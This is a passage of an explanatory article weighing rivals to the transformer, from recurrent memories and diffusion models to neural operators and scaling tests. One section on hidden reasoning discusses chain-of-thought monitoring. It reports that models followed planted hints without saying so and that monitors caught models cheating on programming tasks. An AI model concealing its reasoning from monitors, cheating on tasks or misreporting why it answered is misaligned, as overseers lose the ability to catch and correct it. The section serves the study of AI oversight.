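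Kosowski and colleagues compared Hatchlings with transformers at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights. The transformers were based on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 design, with newer position encoding. Loss fell similarly with size for both. On translation, a Hatchling with extra gates matched the transformer at every size, and the researchers report that Hatchlings generally learned more from each token of data. These results are respectable, but the baseline is old. The translation models also trained on passages of only 2,048 characters, less than a page, so the comparison provides little evidence about the long tasks that motivated the design.

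A follow-up from August 2026 tests the idea of reasoning without words more directly. BDH-CQ stores the examples from an ARC puzzle in a recurrent memory, then repeatedly updates a separate workspace and decodes only the final grid. Unlike the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, it doesn't train on the examples from the evaluation puzzles. Engdahl and colleagues report that a version with 150 million weights solved 29.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with two attempts at each, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. They say an independent audit reproduced the score, but the auditors are co-authors of the paper.

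OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% at 57 times the cost, or about 11 times the cost after a price cut in July. The comparison is skewed in BDH-CQ's favor because it sets Pathway's hardware cost against OpenAI's selling price, and a model specialized for grid puzzles against a general-purpose one.

The more revealing puzzles involve sorting bars by height, with up to four bars in the examples. BDH-CQ was nearly perfect with five bars, but solved 29 of 36 puzzles with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. That last score rose to 13 of 24 when one example had eight bars. So BDH-CQ also has trouble with problems longer than its examples, the same weakness Kosowski sees in written reasoning.

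### LeCun on predicting tokens

LeCun objects to what models learn to predict. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will change and what its actions will do. Most details of the future are impossible to predict. A model that has to predict every pixel of a video wastes effort on the movement of individual leaves, which matters less than an approaching car.

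In talks since 2023, LeCun has also argued that generating text token by token can't be made reliable. He reasons that if every token has a probability $e$ of leading the answer irrecoverably astray, an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e=0.001$, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005% for 10,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that a model can't recover from errors is doubtful. A model that checks its work can correct a mistake on the next line, and reasoning models now routinely write many thousands of tokens before reaching a correct answer. The argument about unpredictable detail is better. It applies more to video than to text, because people leave out most irrelevant detail when they write.

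LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The model sees part of an image or video, $x$, and has to predict a representation of the hidden part, $y$. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert P(E(x))-\bar{E}(y)\rVert,$$

where the encoder $E$ turns its input into vectors and $P$ is the predictor. The encoder is free to leave out whatever can't be predicted. It could also cheat by giving every input the same vector, which would reduce the error to zero. To discourage this, the second encoder, $\bar{E}$, is a slowly updated average of the first, and the training signal doesn't pass through it.

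V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, is among the largest tests. It has up to about a billion weights and was trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. It predicts a representation of the result of each possible movement, then chooses the movements whose predicted result is closest to the representation of the goal.

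This is good evidence for learning from video, but V-JEPA 2 is a vision transformer. VL-JEPA, a later model that predicts a representation of an answer and turns it into words only when needed, is also a transformer. Even if LeCun is entirely right about prediction, the transformer would still be the network that makes the predictions.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion models give up left-to-right generation but still predict tokens. LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), is the best-known open example. During training, a program picks a random share $t$ between 0 and 1 and masks each token with that probability. The model then predicts the masked tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Its loss is

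$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p(x_i\mid x^{(t)})\right],$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the partly masked text, and dividing by $t$ keeps heavily masked passages from dominating. To answer a question, the model

1. starts with an answer made up entirely of masks;
2. predicts every masked token at once;
3. keeps the predictions it is most confident about and masks the rest again;
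4. repeats this until no masks remain.

Filling in several tokens at once is fast but can produce combinations that don't fit together. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally good answers. A model that chooses each word independently will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Filling in one word first avoids this but takes another step, and a model that needs one step per token loses its speed advantage. The KV cache is also harder to use, because a change anywhere can affect the keys and values everywhere else. Many newer models therefore generate blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block.

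LLaDA has 8 billion weights and trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9 on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 65.4 for Llama 3 8B, which had trained on about 15 trillion. Commercial diffusion models have focused on speed. Inception Labs reported that the smallest version of Mercury, its coding model, generated more than 1,100 tokens per second on an H100. Google reported 1,479 tokens per second for its experimental Gemini Diffusion. That model roughly matched Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model, on coding, but scored only 40.4% on graduate-level science questions, compared with Flash-Lite's 56.5%.

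The 2026 models are larger and more capable. Mercury 2 added reasoning at about 1,000 tokens per second. LLaDA2.1 has 100 billion weights and can revise tokens it has already filled in. Its developers at Ant Group built the previous version by converting a conventional language model, which was possible because the two kinds of model can use the same network. LLaDA is a transformer without the mask that hides later tokens, and most other diffusion language models also use transformers. If diffusion models replaced conventional ones, text would be generated very differently, but most of the architecture would stay the same.

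### Neural operators for physics

Neural operators are a clearer departure. They come from physics, where the data are continuous fields such as temperature or pressure, and they learn to turn one function into another, for example today's temperature map into tomorrow's. An ordinary network instead works on lists of numbers and depends on the grid on which the field was measured.

The Fourier neural operator, which Zongyi Li, Anima Anandkumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by splitting the field into waves. Each layer multiplies the strengths of the longest waves by learned weights, converts the result back into a field and combines it with a local transformation. Because the learned weights apply to waves rather than grid points, the same model can work on a finer grid. The operation also suits large fields, since the standard method for splitting $N$ points into waves takes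 on the order of $N\log N$ steps, while full attention compares all $N^2$ pairs.

Anandkumar and her husband, Benedikt Jenik, have built a company, Accelerated Understanding, on this technology and presented its first model on August 25, 2026. According to *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, the model does not use a transformer and handled five trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about five million times what leading language models usually accept. The founders want to sell it for chip design, robotics, weather forecasting and geology.

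The figure of five trillion values reflects impressive engineering, but a piece of physical data is very different from a word. That many values would fill a cube with about 17,100 points along each edge, and neighboring points in a physical field are usually similar. The figure also doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are.

Transformers are still used even in this domain. Pangu-Weather, a leading forecasting model that Huawei published in 2023, is one. Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems* describes a general method, developed by Anandkumar's own group, for converting existing language and vision architectures into neural operators. In tests on fluid flow, the converted models stayed accurate at resolutions not used in training. Another design could therefore lead the physics market while some of the winning models still borrow from the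 transformer. This success is not evidence that neural operators would be good at language, which has no finer grid to move to.

### Who is betting on a successor

The transformer's inventors disagree about its future. Łukasz Kaiser defends it, Jones is looking for something else, and Noam Shazeer may be doing both. Google brought Shazeer back in 2024 in a deal worth about $2.7 billion, and he helped lead its Gemini models until he left for OpenAI in June 2026. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced that Shazeer would lead architecture research, according to *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. 龙, in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI*, reports that the job covers both new architectures and further development of the transformer, so OpenAI evidently thinks architecture is worth an expensive hire but has not given up on the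 transformer.

Jerry Tworek, who led much of the work on OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company in January 2026 and founded Core Automation, a laboratory that aims to find new learning methods and architectures that scale better than transformers. LeCun left Meta around the same time to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. These moves show that well-informed people consider a successor plausible enough to spend years on, but they are weak evidence about the odds, because a founder can reasonably pursue a long shot if the payoff is large enough.

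### The dispute over hidden reasoning

A model that reasons without writing would also remove one of the main ways to supervise it. Developers can read a chain of thought, or have another model read it, and sometimes catch a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes called this a fragile opportunity and warned that architectures with hidden reasoning could end it. Their argument depends on the same bottleneck that Kosowski wants to remove. When a problem needs more steps in sequence than a standard transformer has layers, the model has to write down intermediate results, which is inefficient but leaves a record.

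Kaiser replies that the written steps are already incomplete, so a reader never had a full view. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) supports him. Researchers slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

An incomplete record can still be useful. A model can follow a hint without writing much down, but a long and difficult plan shows up more in its written reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. Kaiser's point is a reason to value written reasoning less, but not to consider hidden reasoning equally safe.

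Jones answers that a new design could be easier to interpret than a transformer, and some early evidence supports this. In the Dragon Hatchling, Kosowski and colleagues found individual connections that strengthened whenever the text concerned a particular concept, even in models with fewer than 100 million weights. A supervisor could in principle watch such connections directly instead of relying on what the model writes about itself.

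But recognizing a concept is much easier than following an argument through hundreds of hidden steps. The auditors had no access to the weights of BDH-CQ, the Pathway system that reasons this way, and Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret. Engdahl and colleagues worked out how it fails by giving it new puzzles and studying the answers, as people must with any model whose reasoning they can't see.

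## Whether a fixed-size memory can do what attention does

Researchers have studied the limits of fixed-size memories closely since 2023, while most of the radical designs are too new for their limits to be well understood. The main weakness researchers have found in fixed-size memories is exact recall, which attention does well. Early state-space models are also poor at tracking things that change, even though a recurrent state was supposed to be good at this. Transformers share that second weakness.

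### The counting argument

Once a recurrent model has read a text, it knows only what its state contains. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values, so the model can give at most $2^b$ different answers when someone asks it to repeat the text. With a vocabulary of $D$ tokens, there are $D^L$ possible texts of $L$ tokens. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, conclude that the share of texts the model can repeat correctly is at most

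$$\frac{2^b}{D^L}.$$

A state of 128 by 128 numbers at 16 bits each holds 262,144 bits. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries about 17.6 bits, so this state can hold at most about 14,900 such tokens. Beyond that, each additional token divides the best possible chance of copying the whole sequence perfectly by 200,000. A KV cache has no such limit because it grows with the text.

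The bound is too pessimistic for real text, which is partly predictable and so takes fewer bits to store than random tokens. It also applies to the whole state, which in large models is spread across thousands of heads. Kimi K3's recurrent layers have 6,624 heads with 32-bit states, or about 3.5 billion bits. By this count they could hold 197 million random tokens, nearly 190 times the model's context window. If the number of bits were the only obstacle, K3 would not need its attention layers.

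In practice, learned memories store far less than their capacity allows. Keys interfere with one another once there are more than 128 per head, and the model has to select what to store before it receives the question. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. The Mamba models predicted text slightly better, and the larger ones had states with enough bits to hold the test passages. But the smallest transformer, with 410 million weights, copied passages much better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Shuffling the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, hurt both kinds of model, Mamba more than Pythia. The largest Mamba failed on every shuffled passage of 300 tokens.

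The same gap appeared when the researchers gave each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer beat the largest Mamba.

A transformer can copy a passage without memorizing the whole of it. It searches the original for the last few tokens it wrote and outputs the token that comes next there. Jelassi and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for this, provided no run of tokens as long as the search term appears twice. A small transformer they trained from scratch seems to have learned this method, since its accuracy began to drop when the text contained repeated runs of five or more tokens. In another experiment, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth of the examples the best recurrent model needed.

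The order of question and text matters a great deal. When the search term came after the text, recurrent models did poorly on texts longer than those in training, but when it came first, they did perfectly because they could ignore everything that didn't match. A service could therefore put the user's question before the document, though this doesn't help with a new question asked after the model has read it.

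### Recall in ordinary text

Exact recall matters in ordinary text as well as in unusual tasks such as copying random strings. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and looked for the tokens on which attention did better. Tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text but rare in the training data, such as a surname after a first name, made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and its rivals.

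The rivals were mostly designs such as Hyena, H3 and an early RWKV. At about 360 million weights, RWKV had a perplexity of 3.82 on the recall tokens, compared with 1.98 for attention. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On all other tokens RWKV was slightly better, at 10.51 against 10.62 for attention. An attention model with 70 million weights beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion on recall.

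These older designs combine tokens with weights that don't depend on the text, which makes it hard to match a name with an earlier occurrence at an arbitrary distance. Mamba's weights do depend on the text, so it should do better. The same group tested this in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024). Each model read a list of pairs, such as A 4, B 3, C 6, and then had to give the right number for each letter. With the same amount of memory, Mamba recalled the pairs more accurately than the other existing designs, including sliding-window attention. But within each design, more memory almost always meant better recall, and Arora and colleagues proved that any recurrent model needs memory that grows in proportion to the input to solve the task in general.

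They also introduced a model called Based, which combines linear attention with a sliding window of about 64 tokens. With 1.3 billion weights, Based got 24.4% on a test of extracting facts from regulatory documents, about twice Mamba's 12.9%. A transformer got 73.2%. On common-sense questions, which are short, all three scored within a percentage point of one another.

The recurrent layers of 2026 are better, but they still do not match attention. Lahoti and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-weight models on texts of up to 2,000 tokens. The hybrid in the table has one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers.

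| Test | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba-3 | Mamba-3 hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (facts from regulatory documents) | 58.4 | 28.3 | 23.4 | 65.9 |
| SWDE (facts from web pages) | 48.9 | 32.7 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 46.6 | 40.0 | 40.1 | 47.0 |
| TriviaQA (general questions) | 67.5 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |

The recurrent models score close to models with attention on general questions, where a model can often rely on what it learned in training, but fall far behind when the answer is an arbitrary detail in the text. Siems and colleagues found the same pattern with Kimi Delta Attention. A purely recurrent model with 1.3 billion weights scored 30.4 on FDA, while a version with attention in a quarter of its layers scored 64.8.

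### Whether some tasks require quadratic time

Another argument concerns computation instead of memory. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) consider a model that must find the two most similar of $n$ documents. The obvious method, comparing every pair, takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons. They prove that if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

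That hypothesis is about logical formulas. To find out whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a formula, a program can try all $2^n$ assignments. The hypothesis is that for formulas with long enough clauses no method is substantially faster. It limits document comparison because a fast way of finding matching pairs would also solve formulas quickly:

1. Split the variables into two halves, and list the $N=2^{n/2}$ possible assignments for each half.
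2. Turn each partial assignment into a list of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every clause that it fails to satisfy.
3. Look for one list from each half such that no clause has a 1 in both. Together, the two assignments satisfy the whole formula.

If a program could find such a pair in $N^{1.9}$ steps, it would solve the formula in about $2^{0.95n}$ steps, which the hypothesis rules out. Alman and Yu extend this result to finding similar documents and show that accepting an approximately best pair doesn't help in general. They also show that a single attention unit, with small feed-forward networks before and after it, can decide whether any pair of documents is more similar than a given threshold. The task suits attention because attention already computes a score for every pair.

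A purely recurrent model does an amount of work proportional to the text, so for large enough inputs it must fail on some collections of documents. The result is less damaging than it may sound:

- It concerns the worst case and very large inputs, and gives no figure for a million tokens of ordinary prose.
- Looking up one fact takes a single pass through the text, so nothing in the theorem prevents a linear-time model from doing it.
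- The theorem limits time, whatever the architecture. A recurrent model that reread the collection once for each document would do quadratic work with a fixed-size memory, and the theorem would not apply to it.

The theorem's limit doesn't apply to hybrids either, because even one full-attention layer makes the total work quadratic. Nor does it apply to DeepSeek Sparse Attention, whose indexer still scores every earlier token. The theorem therefore separates purely linear models from everything else, and is no reason to prefer a transformer to a hybrid such as Kimi K3.

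It also looks unlikely that any program will compute ordinary attention exactly in much less than quadratic time. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) explains that, under the same hypothesis, attention needs nearly quadratic time when queries and keys can have large entries and the number of entries in each grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Faster algorithms exist if the entries are small, which forces the model to spread its attention almost evenly, or if the keys are very short. Keys of 128 numbers are not obviously short enough, since the base-2 logarithm of the length of a million-token text is only about 20.

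### Tracking a changing state

Recurrent models ought to have the advantage in tracking something that changes step by step. Suppose five balls lie under five cups, and a text describes a series of swaps. A reader only has to remember the current arrangement. A traditional recurrent network can do the same, updating its memory at every swap, however long the text is.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba, like transformers, can't do this for texts of unlimited length. The proof assumes that two classes of problems from circuit theory are different, as most researchers believe. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ also allows the number of steps to grow with the logarithm of the length. Tracking five objects is among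 the hardest problems in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, and *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses it as a test because every other tracking problem in the class can be converted into it. With a fixed number of layers, transformers, S4 and Mamba can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so if the two classes differ, none of these models can track the balls.

For a transformer, the reason is that each layer processes all the swaps at once and the number of layers is fixed. Mamba does pass a state from token to token, but each token can only multiply the entries of the old state by decay factors, and a product of numbers is the same in any order, whereas the result of a series of swaps depends on their order. Starting from A, B, C, swapping the first two cups and then the last two gives B, C, A, while reversing the order of the swaps gives C, A, B.

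Merrill and colleagues tested the prediction by training small models on three tracking problems, each with 60 possible states. On the problems where order mattered, transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers for longer sequences. A classic recurrent network needed only one layer at every length, as did a modified state-space model in which each token determined a full transition matrix. Mamba and S4 often needed fewer layers than the transformer, which gave them some advantage in practice. On one of the problems, the models needed more layers as sequences grew even though $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits can solve it, which suggests that training may fail to find a solution that exists.

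How much this limit matters in practice depends on the form of the task. When the text gives only the starting and ending square of each move, tracking a chess game is as hard as tracking the balls. The usual notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. Chen and colleagues note that a model can also get around the limit by using external tools or by writing out its reasoning, such as the arrangement after each swap.

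### Negative and complex eigenvalues

Recurrent layers can overcome much of this weakness with a small change to their updates. An eigenvalue is the factor by which an update stretches the state along a given direction. In Mamba and Mamba-2 the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so the old state can only shrink. A negative eigenvalue lets the update flip the state along a direction, and a pair of complex eigenvalues lets it rotate the state.

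In the delta rule, flipping only requires letting the step size $\beta$ go up to 2 instead of 1. Suppose the memory holds the numbers (3, 5), the key is (0.707, −0.707) and the new value is 0. With $\beta=1$ the result is (4, 4), which averages the two numbers and loses their order. With $\beta=2$ the result is (5, 3), which swaps them.

One layer of this kind can follow any series of single swaps. A token that rearranges several objects at once is harder to follow because it may require several swaps in one update. DeltaProduct, an extension of DeltaNet, handles this by applying the delta rule several times per token, which takes more computation. Mamba-3 uses rotations instead. Lahoti and colleagues report that on modular arithmetic with brackets, Mamba-3 scored 87.8, a Gated DeltaNet that allows negative eigenvalues scored 93.5, and Mamba-2 scored 0.9.

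Standard Kimi Delta Attention has only real eigenvalues. Complex KDA, Siems and colleagues' version, which combines two reflections into a rotation, can also have complex ones. In their tests, one layer trained on sequences of up to 32 steps tracked every rearrangement of three objects on much longer sequences. It also did well with four objects, but less accurately as the sequences got longer. Versions with only one of the two extensions failed.

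Tracking the rearrangements of five objects remains difficult. Siems and colleagues prove, under fairly mild conditions, that one layer of Complex KDA cannot track all of them, though three layers can in principle. One layer is enough in theory for the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps, but standard training from a random start never produced that solution. A model that started close to the known solution did learn it.

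It is also unclear how much language models gain from better tracking. At 1.3 billion weights, Complex KDA averaged 54.06% on common-sense benchmarks, compared with 54.09% for the standard layer trained the same way. The benchmarks may contain little that needs tracking. The model with Complex KDA learned to use the additional range, mostly in its first two layers, but Siems and colleagues don't yet know what for.

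### What a plain sliding window can do

Many groups had retrofitted trained transformers with linear attention and reported that most of the original quality survived. *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, August 2026) compared this approach with a simpler change to the same transformers, which restricted each token to attending to the first four tokens of the text and the 60 most recent, with no further training. The first four are kept because attention weights have to sum to one, and transformers learn to put unneeded weight on the opening tokens.

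This model with a 64-token window kept 93.2% of the original score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and 99.0% of the average over six benchmarks. The best retrofit, QRWKV6, kept 92.4% on MMLU and 99.1% of the average after training on 350 to 700 million tokens. The window had the best average for nine of the eleven transformers tested. One of the nine is doubtful, because the window's scores for QwQ-32B are identical to the original model's on all six tests, which looks like a copying error.

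If a model can keep 99% of its score with access to only 64 tokens, the benchmarks evidently require very little memory. Five of the six benchmarks are also among the common-sense tests on which recurrent models trained from scratch have matched transformers. Those ties are therefore poor evidence that a fixed-size memory can replace attention, though they are good evidence about general language ability.

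The methods' results differ more on harder tests. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small transformer from Alibaba. The long-document tests use texts of up to 16,000 tokens. QRWKV7 is a version of the Qwen model retrofitted with a recurrent state.

| Test | Full attention | Window of 64 | Window of 512 | QRWKV7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.6 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
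| HumanEval (coding) | 64.0 | 12.8 | 39.6 | 45.1 |
| LongBench (long documents) | 36.5 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| RULER (retrieval) | 98.6 | 4.0 | 22.7 | 10.9 |
| BABILong, 8,000 tokens (scattered facts) | 62.2 | 31.5 | 43.6 | 48.4 |

With a 64-token window, a model can't solve a mathematics problem, presumably because the question leaves the window while the model is still working on it. A 512-token window had the best average of the fixed-memory methods for all five models tested this way, though the retrofits scored higher on some individual tests. On LongBench, a retrofit of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 scored 27.3 and the window scored 17.4. Both methods score far below full attention on retrieval.

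Another test required finding a single item hidden in 4,096 tokens. Using only the 512-token window, the model found it in 19% to 23% of cases, depending on the version of the test. If the items were spread evenly, about an eighth of them would have been inside the window. LoLCATs, a retrofit that combines linear attention with a window of the same size, found the item in only 6% to 17% of cases, so its linear memory apparently made retrieval worse overall.

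These results are strong evidence against retrofitting models with little training, but much weaker evidence against recurrence. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues left out hybrids with full-attention layers, the designs that large developers use. The retrofits also started from weights that had learned to rely on attention, and most had little training to adapt. By contrast, Mamba, which was trained from scratch, recalled more than a sliding window with the same amount of memory in the letter-and-number test by Arora and colleagues. Gated DeltaNet, also recurrent from the start of its training, found most of the items in Yang and colleagues' test with 4,000 tokens of essays, far more than a 512-token window could have covered.

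## Whether wins at small scale survive at large scale

Most controlled comparisons between attention and its rivals use models with at most a few billion weights, because few groups can afford to train a large model twice. A developer planning a model hundreds of times larger has to guess whether the result will carry over, and often it doesn't. Researchers have proposed many improvements to the transformer since 2017, usually with favorable results in the original paper, but the leading models use only a few of them.

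### Improvements that did not transfer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in one codebase, trained them with the same data and settings, and compared them with an ordinary transformer of 223 million weights. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mainly small adjustments (such as a different activation function in the feed-forward layers), designs that used more weights or ran more slowly, and designs first developed in the codebase the study used. Two kinds of convolution meant to replace attention ended with losses of 1.99 and 2.05, worse than the transformer's 1.84.

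Errors in the rebuilt versions are unlikely to explain the gap. Narang and colleagues contacted the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. Tuning explains only part of the gap. The researchers tried 25 more settings for the Universal Transformer, an early looped model, and cut its loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.27, which was still higher than the ordinary transformer's 2.18 with no special tuning.

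In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) varied model size as well as design, training over 100 models of about ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion weights. The table shows the loss of five designs at the smallest and largest sizes, and the slope of a line fitted to each design's quality against compute. A higher slope means faster improvement.

| Design | Loss at 16–26 million weights | Loss at 2.2–2.9 billion weights | Slope |
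|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| Transformer with gated feed-forward layers | 2.35 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 1.75 | 0.32 |
| Performer | 2.88 | not trained | 0.25 |

At the smallest size tested, lightweight convolution nearly matched the standard transformer, and the Evolved Transformer, the product of an automated search, slightly beat it. Neither result held at over two billion weights, where both designs trailed. Performer, an early form of linear attention, started behind and improved more slowly. Its score improved by 2.7% between about 220 and 740 million weights, compared with 8.4% for the transformer.

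These slopes are rough estimates, each based on a handful of model sizes. Gated feed-forward layers later became standard even though their slope was slightly lower than the plain transformer's. Performer lacked both the gates and the delta rule used in current recurrent layers, so its poor result is weak evidence about Kimi Delta Attention.

The pattern has persisted. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer modifications at Tencent on models with 1.2 billion weights, scoring each model by its average over 12 benchmarks. They trained the unmodified transformer three times with different random seeds and got 48.2%, 48.2% and 48.5%. Luck alone can therefore produce a lead of a few tenths of a point, which is about the size of Gated DeltaNet's lead over the transformer in the comparison by Lahoti and colleagues. After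 a correction for the number of tests, only two modifications clearly beat the unmodified transformer. With one of those two, training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion weights.

Small-scale tests can also make a useful method look harmful. In the same study, attention residuals lowered the average by six points, yet Moonshot built them into Kimi K3 and found a small, consistent gain. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues used texts of only 1,024 tokens and did not tune the settings for each method. They also left out the transformer's main rivals, linear attention and state-space models, so their study shows only how unreliable small wins are in general.

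### Kaiser's test: a handicap or a worse slope

Łukasz Kaiser, who helped invent the Universal Transformer and Performer, has seen promising alternatives disappoint. His test is whether a challenger's disadvantage stays constant or grows as compute increases. Better software and tuning may remove a constant handicap, even if the challenger needs, say, 50 times as much compute as a transformer for the same result at every size. But if the challenger improves more slowly as compute grows, engineering can only postpone the point at which it falls behind.

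In many experiments, loss falls roughly as a power of training compute. Suppose the incumbent's exponent is $a$, the challenger's is $b$, and the challenger wastes all but one part in $h$ of its compute. Measuring compute $C$ and loss $L$ relative to the point where the two curves would meet without the handicap gives

$$L_{\text{incumbent}}=C^{-a},\qquad L_{\text{challenger}}=(C/h)^{-b}.$$

Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives $b(\ln C-\ln h)=a\ln C$, so the challenger catches up at

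$$C^{*}=h^{\,b/(b-a)}.$$

With $a=0.05$ and a 50-fold handicap, a challenger with an exponent of 0.06 catches up at $50^6$, or about 16 billion, times the compute at which the unhandicapped curves meet. With an exponent of 0.10, it catches up at $50^2$, or 2,500, times that compute. If engineers reduce the handicap from 50-fold to fivefold, these multiples fall to 15,625 and 25.

By the same formula, a challenger can look good in a paper but lose its advantage at larger scale. Suppose it starts twice as efficient as the transformer ($h=1/2$) but has an exponent of 0.045. Its lead disappears at $2^9=512$ times the compute, which is well within the gap between research and production. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per training token, training MiniMax-M2 took about 2,200 times as much compute as training the 1.3-billion-weight models that Yang and colleagues used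 to test Gated DeltaNet.

Real loss curves are less tidy because text is never fully predictable, so loss can't fall below some floor. A poor estimate of that floor distorts the estimated exponent. Small differences between exponents also have little effect, since a difference of 0.01 changes the loss by only about 5% over a hundredfold increase in compute. Some differences in slope are still clear. When OpenAI compared transformers with LSTMs in 2020, the LSTMs' gains were already flattening at around 100 million weights.

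### Matched comparisons at larger sizes

Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia ran one of the first large matched tests in 2024, training models with 8 billion weights on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but still had the weakness in recall seen at smaller scale, lagging on copying and on learning from examples in the prompt. Adding some attention still remedied this at 8 billion weights, and a hybrid with mostly Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average.

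*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to applying Kaiser's test to a purely recurrent design. It analyzes 672 training runs of xLSTM and Llama 2-style transformers, with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For any given amount of compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss. The largest run took about 30,000 times as much compute as the smallest. That range is wide enough to reveal many challengers whose advantage fades with scale, although M2 took about 20 times as much compute as the largest run.

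When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, xLSTM and the transformer reached about the same loss at the same number of weights. xLSTM won because its layers need less arithmetic than attention, which left enough compute for a larger model. At a fixed text length, attention's share of the arithmetic falls as a model's vectors get wider, so this saving should shrink in larger models. The saving grows with longer texts, but a transformer could get part of it by using sparse attention.

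The study also measured only loss, which can hide a specific weakness. Zhao and colleagues report that replacing a transformer's softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token independently, raised the loss by just 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points. Exact recall affects only a small share of tokens in ordinary text, so a recurrent model could have an excellent average loss and still be bad at it. Three of the study's five authors work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and the team based the training settings for both designs on those of an earlier xLSTM model.

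The comparison most relevant to Kimi K3 is Moonshot's own test of Kimi Linear, a hybrid that uses 3 billion of its 48 billion weights for any one token. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a full-attention model, which used latent attention throughout, and a hybrid built on Gated DeltaNet. They trained all three on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, they report 51.0 for Kimi Linear, 47.9 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 47.2 for full attention. On RULER, the retrieval test, at 128K tokens, Kimi Linear scored 84.3, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid 80.5 and full attention 81.3.

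This is good evidence that a hybrid can match full attention at a useful size, and moderately good evidence that it can beat it. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid only tied with full attention, so the win seems to depend on which recurrent layer is used. Another developer has since found a similar difference. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention in models with 5 to 15 billion weights lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised the MMLU-Pro score by 5 points. That test did not include full attention.

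Kimi Linear also provides a result at only one size, which isn't enough to measure how performance changes with scale. Its training used about one seventieth of M2's compute, so a slightly worse scaling exponent could have gone unnoticed.

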